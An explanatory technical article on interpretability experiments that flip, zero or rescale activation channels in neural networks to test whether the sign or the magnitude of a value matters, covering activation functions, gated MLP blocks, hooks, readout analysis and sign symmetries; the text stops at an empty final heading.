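# Flipping and Zeroing Activation Channels to Test Whether Sign or Magnitude Matters

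## Channels, signed activations and edits during a forward pass

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Many of these internal numbers can be either positive or negative. Flipping and zeroing are simple ways to test whether the sign matters. While the network runs, a researcher flips one of the numbers by multiplying it by -1, or sets it to zero whenever it is negative, and sees how the output changes. The technique belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do.

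Suppose one of these numbers is -3 for some inputs and +3 for others. The later layers might respond to the difference in sign, respond only to the size, which is 3 either way, or not respond to the number at all. Language model researchers often take the shortcut of saying that a neuron "represents" whatever inputs drive it to a large positive value, as *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes. The shortcut dates from networks in which negative values had no effect on later layers. Most current language models pass on some negative values, so the question of how later layers respond is still open.

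### Layers, activations and channels

The usual building block is a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and then applies a nonlinear function. In the notation of Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, layer $\ell$ computes

$$z^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \varphi(z^{(\ell)}).$$

The weights $W$ and constants $b$ stay fixed once training ends, while $z$ and $h$ depend on the input. Each row of $W$ belongs to one unit, or neuron. For unit $j$, the weighted sum $z_j$ is the pre-activation and $h_j = \varphi(z_j)$ is the post-activation. "Activation" alone means the number the unit outputs for a given input. A forward pass is one run from input to output.

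A channel is one coordinate of a layer's output, at the same position for every input. What it contains depends on the kind of network. Transformer language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and contain MLP blocks, short stacks of layers that process each token separately. In these blocks, a channel is a single neuron, which produces one number per token.

In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a channel is a map of activations. The image classifier in Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, takes pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and its first convolutional layers have 96 channels of the same height and width. Each channel therefore holds 1,024 activations for one picture. The layer computes them with the same weights at different places, and their signs can differ. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines a network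 that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In that network, high values in a channel mark planned pushes on the board, and negative values appear at obstacles.

Transformers also have a residual stream, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* as a vector that each block reads and then updates by adding another vector. Each coordinate of the residual stream is also a channel, but no activation function follows the addition, so its value can go as far below zero as above, and there is no distinction between pre-activation and post-activation. A value of -3 may be the sum of +2 from one block and -5 from another.

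### What activation functions do to negative inputs

ReLU, for years the default nonlinear function, returns $\max(z, 0)$. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed GELU, which is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $z$. SiLU, which many papers call Swish, is $z\,\sigma(z)$ with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya proposed it for game-playing networks in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) expresses all three as the input times a gate between 0 and 1. ReLU's gate is 0 for every negative input. The gates of GELU and SiLU fall gradually toward 0 as the input becomes more negative, so these functions output a fraction of a negative input. The older function tanh has no such gate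 and squeezes its input into the range from -1 to 1.

| Input | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -5 | 0 | -0.000001 | -0.033 | -0.9999 |
| -3 | 0 | -0.004 | -0.142 | -0.995 |
| -1 | 0 | -0.159 | -0.269 | -0.762 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 | 0.995 |

The SiLU column is non-monotonic because, as Elfwing and colleagues note, the function falls to a minimum of about -0.28 near $z = -1.28$ and then rises back towards zero as $z$ becomes more negative. Pre-activations of -5 and about -0.07 both give an output of about -0.033, so someone who records only post-activations cannot tell them apart.

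Göring and colleagues call a function "sign-preserving" if its output has the same sign as its input. They count all four functions in the table as sign-preserving; ReLU qualifies because they class an output of exactly zero as negative. All of these functions except tanh treat the magnitudes of positive and negative inputs very differently.

It therefore matters whether an edit comes before or after the activation function. For a SiLU unit with a pre-activation of -3, flipping the sign before the function turns -3 into +3, and the unit outputs 2.858. Flipping it after the function turns -0.142 into +0.142. The two results differ by a factor of twenty, though both edits are "flipping the neuron's sign". Zeroing negatives gives the same output in either position. Here $\max(z,0)$ before the function and $\max(h,0)$ after it both give 0, and they also agree on positive inputs.

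### Gated blocks

Older MLP blocks have one path. Kong and colleagues write the version in Pythia, a family of openly released language models, as $y = W_{down}(\text{GELU}(W_{up}x))$. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use a gated MLP:

$$y = W_{down}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{gate}x) \odot (W_{up}x)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The input goes through two matrices side by side. One branch passes through the nonlinear function and acts as the gate, and the other stays linear. (The names are a trap: $W_{up}$ comes just before the nonlinear function in the plain block, but in the gated block it is the matrix of the linear branch.)

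This design comes from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), which tested several gates in place of the plain block. A gated block needs three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. The SiLU version (SwiGLU) and the GELU version (GEGLU) predicted missing text best. Shazeer had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU, and Gerstner and Schütze report that Google's Gemma uses GEGLU.

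The sign of a gated neuron's activation is harder to interpret because the activation is the product of the gate's output and the linear branch's output. If the gate's pre-activation is 3 and the linear branch gives -2, the activation is 2.858 × (-2), or about -5.7. A gate pre-activation of -1 with a linear value of +2 also gives a negative activation, about -0.54. If both are negative, the activation is positive. Gerstner and Schütze stress that only an open gate produces a strong activation of either sign, but they also found neurons for which weakly negative gate values clearly mattered.

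An experimenter can therefore act on the gate's pre-activation, on the linear value or on their product. Negating the linear value has exactly the same effect as negating the product. Negating the gate's pre-activation has a different effect, because SiLU then opens a closed gate or closes an open one.

### How a researcher makes an edit

Most experiments of this kind use hooks. A hook is a small function that the software runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes its computation. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register module forward hook*, a documentation page for the most common library in the field, the hook receives the module, its input and its output, and may return a modified output. The network then carries on with the modified numbers. A sign flip on channel `j` of a language-model layer takes a few lines:

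```python
def flip(module, input, output):
    output = output.clone()
    output[..., j] = -output[..., j]
    return output
```

A forward hook runs after its module has finished, so changing the module's input in the hook does not affect its output. To edit a pre-activation, one attaches the hook to the linear layer that produces it, not to the activation function that receives it. Removing the hook restores the original behaviour because the weights never changed.

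Several libraries implement this procedure. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), a single line, `model.submodule.output[:2] = 0`, sets part of a module's output to zero, and the software adds and removes the necessary hooks. In *pyvene* (2024), by Wu, Geiger and colleagues, the edit can be a fixed formula or have trainable parameters. *Penzai + Treescope* (2024) notes that finding the right activation to edit is often a nuisance, because every model implementation names its parts differently.

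Clamping and ablation are two basic operations that come up constantly. Clamping sets chosen values to a fixed number. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* used it to steer an agent whose runtime goals it describes as "algebraically modified". Ablation removes a channel's information by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to the value it had on some unrelated input. These choices can give different results. If a channel is -3 half the time and +3 half the time, its average is zero, so the first two choices are the same. But if a channel stays near -3 on every input, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they may never have received.

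### Probes, weight changes and retraining

Unlike an edit, a probe does not change the forward pass. It is a small classifier trained on recorded activations to predict something about the input. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, uses both on a network that plays Heist, a maze game with coloured keys. Probes on one convolutional layer predicted the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy. This shows that the layer contains the information, but later layers might not use it, so the thesis then clamped activations to test whether they did. Göring and colleagues, reasoning that "informative does not mean causal", also follow probing with edits in their work on image classifiers.

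Changing weights can reproduce some of these edits. Negating every weight that leads out of a neuron has the same effect as flipping the sign of its post-activation, and setting those weights to zero has the same effect as zeroing the post-activation. No fixed change to these weights can reproduce zeroing only the negative values, because a fixed weight multiplies -3 and +3 by the same number, whereas $\max(c,0)$ changes -3 to 0 and keeps +3.

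*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* compares SwiGLU, whose output can grow without limit on the positive side, with a closed-tail gate at the same parameter count. Retraining comparisons like this one test whether a network can learn to do without a property, but not whether a network that already has the property relies on it, because the weights can adapt during training in a way they can't during an edit to a forward pass.

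### Measuring the effect

For classifiers, the measure is accuracy. A network that guesses among ten classes is right 10% of the time, so an edit that lowers accuracy to 10% has destroyed everything that accuracy can detect. Tests of grammar in language models often use pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. BLiMP, which Kong and colleagues use, has 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs. The model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

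Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text in general. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{context}_i)\Big).$$

A model that always divided its probability evenly among five tokens would have a perplexity of 5, and lower is better. In Shazeer's results, the fully trained ReLU block reached a log-perplexity of 1.677 and SwiGLU reached 1.636, which are perplexities of roughly 5.3 and 5.1 if the logarithms are natural. A difference that small can be reason enough to choose one architecture over another, so an edit that doubles a model's perplexity has badly damaged it. Raw values from different texts or tokenisations are not comparable, so the relevant measure is the change from the same model's unedited score.

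For agents in games, behaviour is the natural measure of an edit's effect. In the Heist thesis, the experimenters recorded which object the agent collected first. With no locks in the way and every object within reach, the unedited agent took the blue key first 93% of the time, and they looked for edits that changed this percentage.

### Five readouts of the same channel

Hold every other channel fixed and let $c$ be the one that is sometimes -3 and sometimes +3. The rest of the network then responds to it through some function $f(c)$, the readout. Here are some simple possibilities:

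- $f(c) = wc$, with $w$ a fixed nonzero weight. The values -3 and +3 push the output in opposite directions, and 6 pushes twice as hard as 3. Sign and size both matter.
- $f(c) = \max(c,0) + \max(-c,0) = |c|$. Two later ReLU units with opposite input weights are enough to build this. Only the size matters, which makes the function even: negating its input leaves it unchanged.
- $f(c) = \tanh(10c)$. An input of 0.5 already gives 0.9999, so 0.5 and 3 are practically the same and only the sign matters, except very close to zero.
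- $f(c) = \max(c,0)$. The network treats -3 like 0 but still tells 3 from 6. Here the sign decides whether the size counts at all.
- $f(c)$ is constant, for instance because the outgoing weights are zero. The network ignores the channel.

A probe on $c$ would separate the two groups of inputs perfectly in all five cases, including the last.

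## The edits and what each outcome implies

Edits can separate the five cases. An edit uses a formula to replace the channel's value $c$, and the later layers respond to the new value through the same readout $f$. If the formula flips the sign of $c$ but keeps its magnitude, any change in the output must come from the sign.

| Edit | Formula | -3 becomes | 3 becomes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
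| Sign flip | $-c$ | 3 | -3 | size |
| Zeroing negatives | $\max(c,0)$ | 0 | 3 | positive values |
| Zeroing positives | $\min(c,0)$ | -3 | 0 | negative values |
| Absolute-value edit | $\lvert c\rvert$ | 3 | 3 | size |
| Magnitude replacement | $\mathrm{sign}(c)\,m$, here $m=2$ | -2 | 2 | sign |
| Scaling | $kc$, here $k=2$ | -6 | 6 | sign, if $k>0$, and relative size |
| Offset | $c+b$, here $b=1$ | -2 | 4 | differences between values |
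| Ablation to zero | $0$ | 0 | 0 | nothing |

Some of these are special cases of others. A sign flip is scaling with $k=-1$, and ablation to zero is scaling with $k=0$. The two one-sided edits are averages:

$$\max(c,0)=\frac{c+|c|}{2}, \qquad \min(c,0)=\frac{c-|c|}{2}.$$

Zeroing negatives therefore moves each value exactly half of the way to its absolute value.

Names for these edits vary between papers, so the formula is worth checking. Kong and colleagues list an edit they call flipping the sign of negative post-activations. It leaves positive outputs alone and turns $\text{SiLU}(z)$ into $-\text{SiLU}(z)$ when $z$ is negative, so it is an absolute-value edit in the terms used here.

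Magnitude replacement needs a choice of $m$. Göring and colleagues prove that the best constant for all values of a given sign is the average size of those values. If $M$ is the size and $\mu$ its average among values with sign $s$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(M-m)^2 \mid s] = \text{Var}(M \mid s) + (\mu - m)^2,$$

and only the last term depends on $m$. The two signs can need very different constants. A negative SiLU output never exceeds about 0.28 in size, while positive outputs have no limit, so one average over both signs could turn small negative outputs into values that SiLU cannot produce. ReLU has a similar problem at zero. Göring and colleagues count an output of exactly 0 as negative, so a single constant would turn it into $-m$. With a separate average for each sign it stays at 0, because the ReLU outputs that count as negative have an average size of zero.

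### Even and odd parts

Any readout splits into a part that ignores the sign of its input and a part that reverses with it:

$$f_{\text{even}}(c)=\frac{f(c)+f(-c)}{2}, \qquad f_{\text{odd}}(c)=\frac{f(c)-f(-c)}{2}.$$

The two add up to $f(c)$. Negating $c$ leaves the even part as it was and reverses the odd part, so a flip changes the output by

$$f(-c)-f(c) = -2f_{\text{odd}}(c).$$

A flip thus measures only the odd part. If the output stays the same, the odd part is zero at that value, and the readout does not distinguish $c$ from $-c$.

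Zeroing negative values is harder to interpret because it mixes the even and odd parts of the readout. For a negative $c$, it changes the output by $f(0)-f_{\text{even}}(c)-f_{\text{odd}}(c)$. If $f(c)=|c|$, which is entirely even, zeroing a value of -3 changes the output from 3 to 0 even though the sign makes no difference. If $f(c)=\max(c,0)$, zeroing -3 has no effect, although flipping it would change the output by 3. The even part, $|c|/2$, is 1.5 at -3 and the odd part, $c/2$, is -1.5, so they cancel.

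The same split applies to activation functions, which are the first step in the readout of a pre-activation $z$. The gates of ReLU, GELU and SiLU all satisfy $g(z)+g(-z)=1$ for any nonzero $z$. The odd part of $z\,g(z)$ is therefore

$$\frac{z\,g(z)+z\,g(-z)}{2}=\frac{z}{2}$$

in every case. Only the even parts differ: $|z|/2$ for ReLU, $z(\Phi(z)-\tfrac12)$ for GELU and $z(\sigma(z)-\tfrac12)$ for SiLU. Göring and colleagues give their values at $z=1$ as 0.50, 0.34 and 0.23. At $z=3$ they are 1.50, 1.50 and 1.36, so the three functions differ mostly near zero. Tanh is odd and has no even part.

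Flipping the sign of a pre-activation $z$ changes the unit's output by $-z$, whether the activation function is ReLU, GELU or SiLU. Zeroing a pre-activation of -1, however, changes the output by 0 in a ReLU unit, 0.159 in a GELU unit and 0.269 in a SiLU unit. If flipping pre-activations does more damage in one network than in another, and the pre-activations are of similar size, the difference comes from the later layers, not from which of these functions each network uses.

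### Four edits on four readouts

Suppose a channel takes the values -2, -1, 0.5 and 3 on four inputs. Their mean absolute value, 1.625, is the constant for magnitude replacement. The table gives the outputs of four readouts after each edit, in input order, with changed outputs in bold. It uses $\mathrm{sign}(0)=0$.

| Readout | Unedited | Flip | Zeroing negatives | Absolute value | Magnitude replacement |
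|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | -2, -1, 0.5, 3 | **2, 1, -0.5, -3** | **0, 0**, 0.5, 3 | **2, 1**, 0.5, 3 | **-1.625, -1.625, 1.625, 1.625** |
| $\max(c,0)$ | 0, 0, 0.5, 3 | **2, 1, 0, 0** | 0, 0, 0.5, 3 | **2, 1**, 0.5, 3 | 0, 0, **1.625, 1.625** |
| $\lvert c\rvert$ | 2, 1, 0.5, 3 | 2, 1, 0.5, 3 | **0, 0**, 0.5, 3 | 2, 1, 0.5, 3 | **1.625, 1.625, 1.625, 1.625** |
| $\mathrm{sign}(c)$ | -1, -1, 1, 1 | **1, 1, -1, -1** | **0, 0**, 1, 1 | **1, 1**, 1, 1 | -1, -1, 1, 1 |

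No single edit identifies a readout. The flip changes three of the four, and so does magnitude replacement. Two edits together are enough to separate any two of these readouts:

| To separate | Compare | Result for the first | Result for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and $\max(c,0)$ | flip, zeroing negatives | both change it | only the flip does |
| $c$ and $\lvert c\rvert$ | flip, magnitude replacement | both change it | only the replacement does |
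| $c$ and $\mathrm{sign}(c)$ | flip, magnitude replacement | both change it | only the flip does |
| $\max(c,0)$ and $\lvert c\rvert$ | flip, zeroing negatives | only the flip does | only zeroing does |
| $\max(c,0)$ and $\mathrm{sign}(c)$ | flip, magnitude replacement | both change it | only the flip does |
| $\lvert c\rvert$ and $\mathrm{sign}(c)$ | flip, magnitude replacement | only the replacement does | only the flip does |

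In some rows, one edit would be enough if the channel were known to be in use. The other edit shows that it is, because at least one of the two edits changes the output in every row.

The absolute-value edit doesn't appear in the second table because it changes the same readouts as the flip. It is useful to compare with zeroing negatives because both edits alter only the inputs with a negative $c$, but zeroing removes both sign and size while the absolute-value edit removes only the sign. If zeroing does damage and the absolute-value edit does none, the network was using the size of the negative values.

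Outputs before and after an edit have to be compared input by input, because averages can hide the changes. Magnitude replacement, for example, changes every output of the $|c|$ readout but leaves their average at 1.625.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) may contain a real example of a purely even readout, which treats -3 and +3 alike. The paper studies a language model steered by adding multiples of a concept's direction to its activations. The activation of one internal feature, plotted against steering strength, forms an inverted V. The likely mechanism resembles the two opposed ReLU units that build $|c|$. Other features grow with steering strength, for positive and for negative directions, and suppress this one. Ablating those features raised its activation substantially. Steering strength is a position along a direction rather than a single channel, but flipping its sign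 would leave the feature's activation roughly unchanged.

### Harder readouts

No edit to an unused channel changes the output. A sign flip also has no effect on a channel with an even readout, such as $|c|$, so a flip alone can't distinguish the two. Replacing the magnitude or zeroing the channel can, because either edit would change $|c|$.

A threshold away from zero is harder to notice. A later ReLU unit usually combines the channel with many others, computing something like $\max(wc+r,0)$, where $r$ collects the unit's constant and the other channels' contributions. It switches on at $c=-r/w$, which need not be zero. With $w=1$ and $r=-1$, the outputs for the four values above are 0, 0, 0 and 2. The flip, the absolute-value edit and magnitude replacement all change some outputs and zeroing negatives changes none, which is the same pattern as for $\max(c,0)$. But this readout gives 0 for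 both 0.5 and -2, so it does not use the sign.

Replacing $c$ with $\max(c,t)$ and increasing $t$ in steps locates the true threshold. The outputs of $\max(c,0)$ change as soon as $t$ exceeds 0, and those of the shifted readout change only when $t$ exceeds 1. The threshold may also vary between inputs, because $r$ depends on the other channels. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) traces the thresholds of MLP units to a direction that the residual stream carries, and finds that units fire more readily once the activation's component along that direction is removed.

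Some channels carry different information in different ranges of values. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared switching off a neuron entirely with switching it off only in the activation range associated with one concept. The narrower edit interfered less with other concepts and raised perplexity less. These ranges can lie on the same side of zero. Kong and colleagues looked at the ten token pairs that one Pythia neuron separated most strongly, and in eight of them both pre-activations were negative and differed only in magnitude.

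Zeroing negatives turns both -2 and -1 into 0. The network may then fail only because it has lost the difference between them, even if the sign doesn't matter. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this confound in a related analysis, which they call suggestive, not causal. A better test replaces every negative value with the average of the negative values, -1.5 in this example, which keeps the sign but removes differences in how far below zero the values are. If this does as much damage as zeroing, the damage from zeroing probably came from losing those differences.

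The effect of a channel can also depend on another channel $d$. The simplest case is the product $f(c,d)=cd$, which gated MLPs use. Flipping $c$ changes the output by $-2cd$. If $d$ is positive on half of the inputs and negative on the rest, and its sign is unrelated to $c$, these changes average to zero even though every output has changed. Flipping either channel alone changes the product, but flipping both does not, so comparing single and joint flips gives a test for this kind of interaction.

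Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron of this kind. Its gate detects that a verb should come next, while its linear branch and its output both lie along the direction for the word "review". When the gate is open, the neuron strengthens whatever evidence is already present for or against "review". When the gate's pre-activation is slightly negative, SiLU's output is also negative, so the neuron weakens that evidence instead. The same positive value in the linear branch can therefore push the prediction toward or away from "review", depending on the sign of the gate's output.

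*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) plotted the activations of gated neurons and found that the large ones fall into two groups. The gate's pre-activation is positive in both groups, while the linear branch is positive in one and negative in the other. Large positive activations occur on inputs roughly along the sum of the neuron's two weight rows, and large negative ones on inputs roughly along the linear row minus the gate row. The two rows are close to orthogonal. If they also have similar lengths, their sum and difference are close to orthogonal too. A large negative activation then marks a different pattern from a large positive one, not its opposite, so a flip would replace evidence for one pattern with evidence for another.

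### Displacement

The edits move a channel's value by different amounts, and larger moves usually do more damage. Zeroing moves a value $c$ by $|c|$, flipping its sign moves it by $2|c|$, and scaling it by $k$ moves it by $|1-k||c|$. One-sided edits change only some values. Zeroing negatives moves each negative value by $|c|$, and taking the absolute value moves it by $2|c|$.

How much more damage should the longer move do? Since both ablation and the flip are forms of scaling, let $L(k)$ be the network's average loss (its training error measure) when every value $c$ becomes $kc$. For a neuron, this is equivalent to scaling its outgoing weights by $k$. Training adjusts those weights to lower the loss, so if it has reached a minimum, a slight change in $k$ makes no difference to first order: $L'(1)=0$. That leaves the quadratic term:

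$$L(k)-L(1)\approx \tfrac12 L''(1)\,(1-k)^2.$$

With $k=0$ the factor $(1-k)^2$ is 1, and with $k=-1$ it is 4. A flip should cost about four times as much as zeroing.

A weaker version holds without the quadratic approximation. If the loss curve is convex between $k=-1$ and $k=1$, its value in the middle is at most the average of its values at the ends. So $L(0)\le\tfrac12(L(1)+L(-1))$, and rearranging gives

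$$L(-1)-L(1)\;\ge\;2\,\big(L(0)-L(1)\big).$$

The flip then costs at least twice as much, if zeroing costs anything.

The four-value example shows the factor of four exactly. Take the linear readout $f(c)=c$ and let the loss be the squared difference from the unedited output, averaged over the four values. Zeroing every value gives a loss of $(4+1+0.25+9)/4$, or about 3.56, and flipping every sign gives 14.25. Zeroing only the negative values gives 1.25, and taking the absolute value gives 5. Flipping therefore hurts more than removing even though a linear readout gives the sign no special role. Kong and colleagues found that inverting the negative outputs of certain neurons raised perplexity more than removing them did, but a linear readout would produce the same ordering.

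Comparisons between flipping and zeroing should use the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss. Quadrupling the loss increase raises the perplexity ratio to the fourth power. If zeroing multiplies perplexity by 1.5, a flip should multiply it by about 5 because of its larger displacement alone.

The quadratic rule also applies to edits other than flips. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* reports two such edits at layer 10. One removed an activation's component along the reference direction, and the other moved that component onto a wrong direction. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities shifted, was 0.52 for the removal and 0.95 for the move, a ratio of 1.8. If the two directions are nearly orthogonal, moving the component displaces the activation by $\sqrt2$ times as much as removing it, so the rule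 predicts a ratio of 2. The paper attributes the larger effect of the move to an error signal on top of the loss of the reference. That explanation is compatible with this arithmetic, but one pair of numbers can't confirm the rule.

The effect does not always grow with the square of the displacement. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step towards a random one and recorded when the effect at a later layer passed a threshold. Near the original activation, there was often a plateau where the later layer barely responded. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) estimated that the effect grows as a power $p$ of the displacement, with $p$ about 2 for ordinary directions and more than 2 for directions that probably correspond to features the model uses. Doubling the displacement multiplies the effect by $2^p$,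 so if $p=3$, flipping would have eight times the effect of zeroing instead of four. A ratio above four may therefore come from a plateau, with no special role for the sign. The measured ratio will be too small when zeroing already does heavy damage, because accuracy cannot fall much below guessing.

A fairer comparison uses two edits with the same displacement. Tripling a value moves it by $2|c|$, exactly as far as a flip, but keeps its sign. For a linear readout with a squared loss, the two cost the same. For $\mathrm{sign}(c)$, tripling costs nothing and the flip changes every output. (Tripled values may lie outside the range that the later layers normally receive, which is a separate difficulty.)

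Controls matched by size can overturn a conclusion drawn from ablation alone. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, replaced the output of one block at a time in several image classifiers with its average. As controls, they applied the same change after shuffling it across channels or reversing its sign in a random half of them, which kept its size the same. In MambaVision-T, the smallest of the three versions they tested, the real ablations and the shuffled controls lowered accuracy almost equally. Averaged over the blocks, the 90% interval for the difference ran from -0.044 to +0.016 percentage points. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, ablating a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than its control did. The drop in accuracy therefore mostly reflected the size and place of the disturbance in MambaVision-T, while a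 good part of it in DeiT-Small reflected what the block had computed.

### When an edit changes behaviour

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that ablation follows the same logic as lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers infer that a brain region is involved in a behaviour if damage to the region impairs that behaviour. Similarly, inferring that a network uses the sign because the edit changed its behaviour requires several premises.

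1. The edit changed the sign and kept the size. A flip and an absolute-value edit meet this condition. Zeroing negatives does not, and it can change the output of a readout that ignores the sign.
2. The output depends on which side of zero the value lies, and not just on how far the value has moved. Without a control of equal displacement, a linear readout and a sign readout both count as successes.
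3. The later layers respond to the edited values as they would to values that occur in normal use.
4. The unedited network relies on the channel for the behaviour in question.

If flipping the sign of one channel changes the output, that alone proves that the readout has a nonzero odd part at the edited values. In this weak sense, the readout uses the sign. The stronger claim, that the sign matters and the magnitude does not, also requires that replacing the magnitude leave the behaviour intact.

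The premise that the model relies on the channel is the easiest to overlook, because a flip does more than remove the channel. Subtracting the channel's contribution $c$ once removes it, and subtracting $c$ again adds an equal contribution in the opposite direction, which is a form of steering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary on some set of inputs, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in some context. A flip combines the two, so its effect alone cannot support either claim.

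Suppose two channels always agree in sign and the network outputs $\mathrm{sign}(c+d)$. On one input $c=3$ and $d=2$, so the output is +1. Zeroing $c$ gives $\mathrm{sign}(0+2)$, which is still +1. Flipping $c$ gives $\mathrm{sign}(-3+2)$, which is -1. The flip changes the answer even though the network doesn't need $c$ to get this input right.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that when activation patching, which overwrites activations with values from another run, changes the output, it shows that the patched components can be used to control the behaviour. Other components might work just as well, and the behaviour might survive without these. Running the ablation and the flip on the same inputs is the easiest check.

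### When nothing changes

If an edit leaves the behaviour unchanged, the network may still use the sign. In the simplest case, the edit changed no activations. Zeroing negatives has no effect on a channel that is never negative on the test inputs, whatever the readout. ReLU outputs are never negative. Softplus outputs, $\log(1+e^z)$, are always positive, although Göring and colleagues point out that the pre-activation still has a sign, which indicates the side of the unit's boundary on which the input fell. GELU and SiLU outputs can be negative, so the effect of zeroing depends on the test inputs. For example, a neuron might go negative only on punctuation, and a test set of single words would never show it.

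Rare negatives cause a milder version of the same problem. If a channel is negative on 1% of tokens and zeroing the negative values raises the loss on those tokens by 0.5, the average loss rises by only 0.005. A report of a null result should therefore include the share of values that the edit altered and the average displacement, and preferably the loss on the altered inputs alone.

Redundancy can hide a real dependence. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses two forms of it. In overdetermination, two causes are present and either would be enough. In pre-emption, one cause produces the effect, but a backup would have produced it otherwise. Suppose a network outputs 1 if either $c$ or $d$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and both channels equal 3. Flipping either channel alone changes nothing, but flipping both changes the output to 0. One way to detect such channels is to accept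 as evidence either that removing the value stops the behaviour or that inserting it starts the behaviour. Here, setting $c$ to 3 on an input where both channels are negative would change the output to 1 and reveal the dependence that the single flips missed.

A difference that fails a significance test may be zero, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. Kousar and Zia handle this with an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that an effect is small. They chose a margin of 0.10 percentage points to reflect the variation between random shuffles of the same control, which had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.08 points on a single block. They called the average effect equivalent to zero only if its whole 90% interval lay within that margin. But a fixed margin is easier to meet in networks where no edit does much damage, so they also reported the effect relative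 to the damage, and by that measure MambaVision looked less exceptional.

A null result from a sign flip is far more convincing when replacing the channel's magnitude clearly changes the behaviour on the same inputs. That change shows that the model uses the channel, that the measurement can detect its effect, and that no other component compensates for changes in its magnitude. The natural explanation is then that the readout is even, meaning that it gives the same output for x and −x, at least for the values the channel took.

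## Multiplying by -1: when a sign is only a convention

If flipping a channel's sign changes the output, the later layers respond to that sign. But the choice of which values are positive may still be arbitrary, because for some channels a researcher can flip the sign on every input, change a few weights to match, and get a network that computes exactly the same function.

### Units that can change sign

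The simplest case is a tanh unit. If its incoming weights are $w$, its constant is $b$ and one of its outgoing weights is $a$, it contributes $a\tanh(w\cdot x+b)$ to a unit in the next layer. Tanh is odd, so negating $w$, $b$ and $a$ together makes no difference:

$$(-a)\tanh(-w\cdot x-b)=a\tanh(w\cdot x+b).$$

With a pre-activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, the unit outputs 0.762 and contributes 1.523. The mirrored unit outputs -0.762 and has an outgoing weight of -2, so it also contributes 1.523. The two units' activations have opposite signs on every input.

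The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) credits this symmetry to a 1993 paper by Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen. *Aplicacion de las Redes Neuronales al Reconocimiento de Sistemas Operativos* (2013) explains that each hidden unit can change sign independently, so a layer of $M$ units has $2^M$ equivalent sets of weights. For 300 units, that is about $2\times10^{90}$. Reordering the units also produces equivalent weights. In a network with one hidden layer, sign changes and reordering account for all the symmetries apart from accidental ones.

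A theorem by Fefferman shows that, under certain conditions on the architecture and weights, a tanh network's function determines its weights up to sign changes. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) describes it as the first such theorem for networks with several layers. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) proves a result of this kind for any depth and width, if the weights meet a full-rank condition. Even knowing such a network's function completely would not reveal which sign its hidden units use.

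Training doesn't favour either sign. Common initialisation schemes draw weights symmetrically around zero, so a network and its mirrored copy are equally likely starting points. Gradient descent keeps the two mirrored at every step, so whether a tanh unit ends up positive or negative on plural nouns is down to chance.

ReLU units can be rescaled by positive factors but not negative ones. Ivan and Florian (2020), in *Training highly effective connectivities within neural networks*, use the fact that $\max(0,ax)=a\max(0,x)$ for any $a>0$. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights therefore leaves its contribution unchanged. Negating them all can change it. With a pre-activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, the unit contributes 6, but after negation it contributes $-2\max(-3,0)=0$. GELU and SiLU units can't change sign either, because $\text{SiLU}(-z)$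 equals $\text{SiLU}(z)-z$, not $-\text{SiLU}(z)$, and the same identity holds for GELU.

If the activation function is even, such as $|z|$, the sign of the pre-activation is arbitrary. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) points out that negating a unit's incoming weights and bias then preserves the network's function without any change to the outgoing weights.

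### Gated neurons and the residual stream

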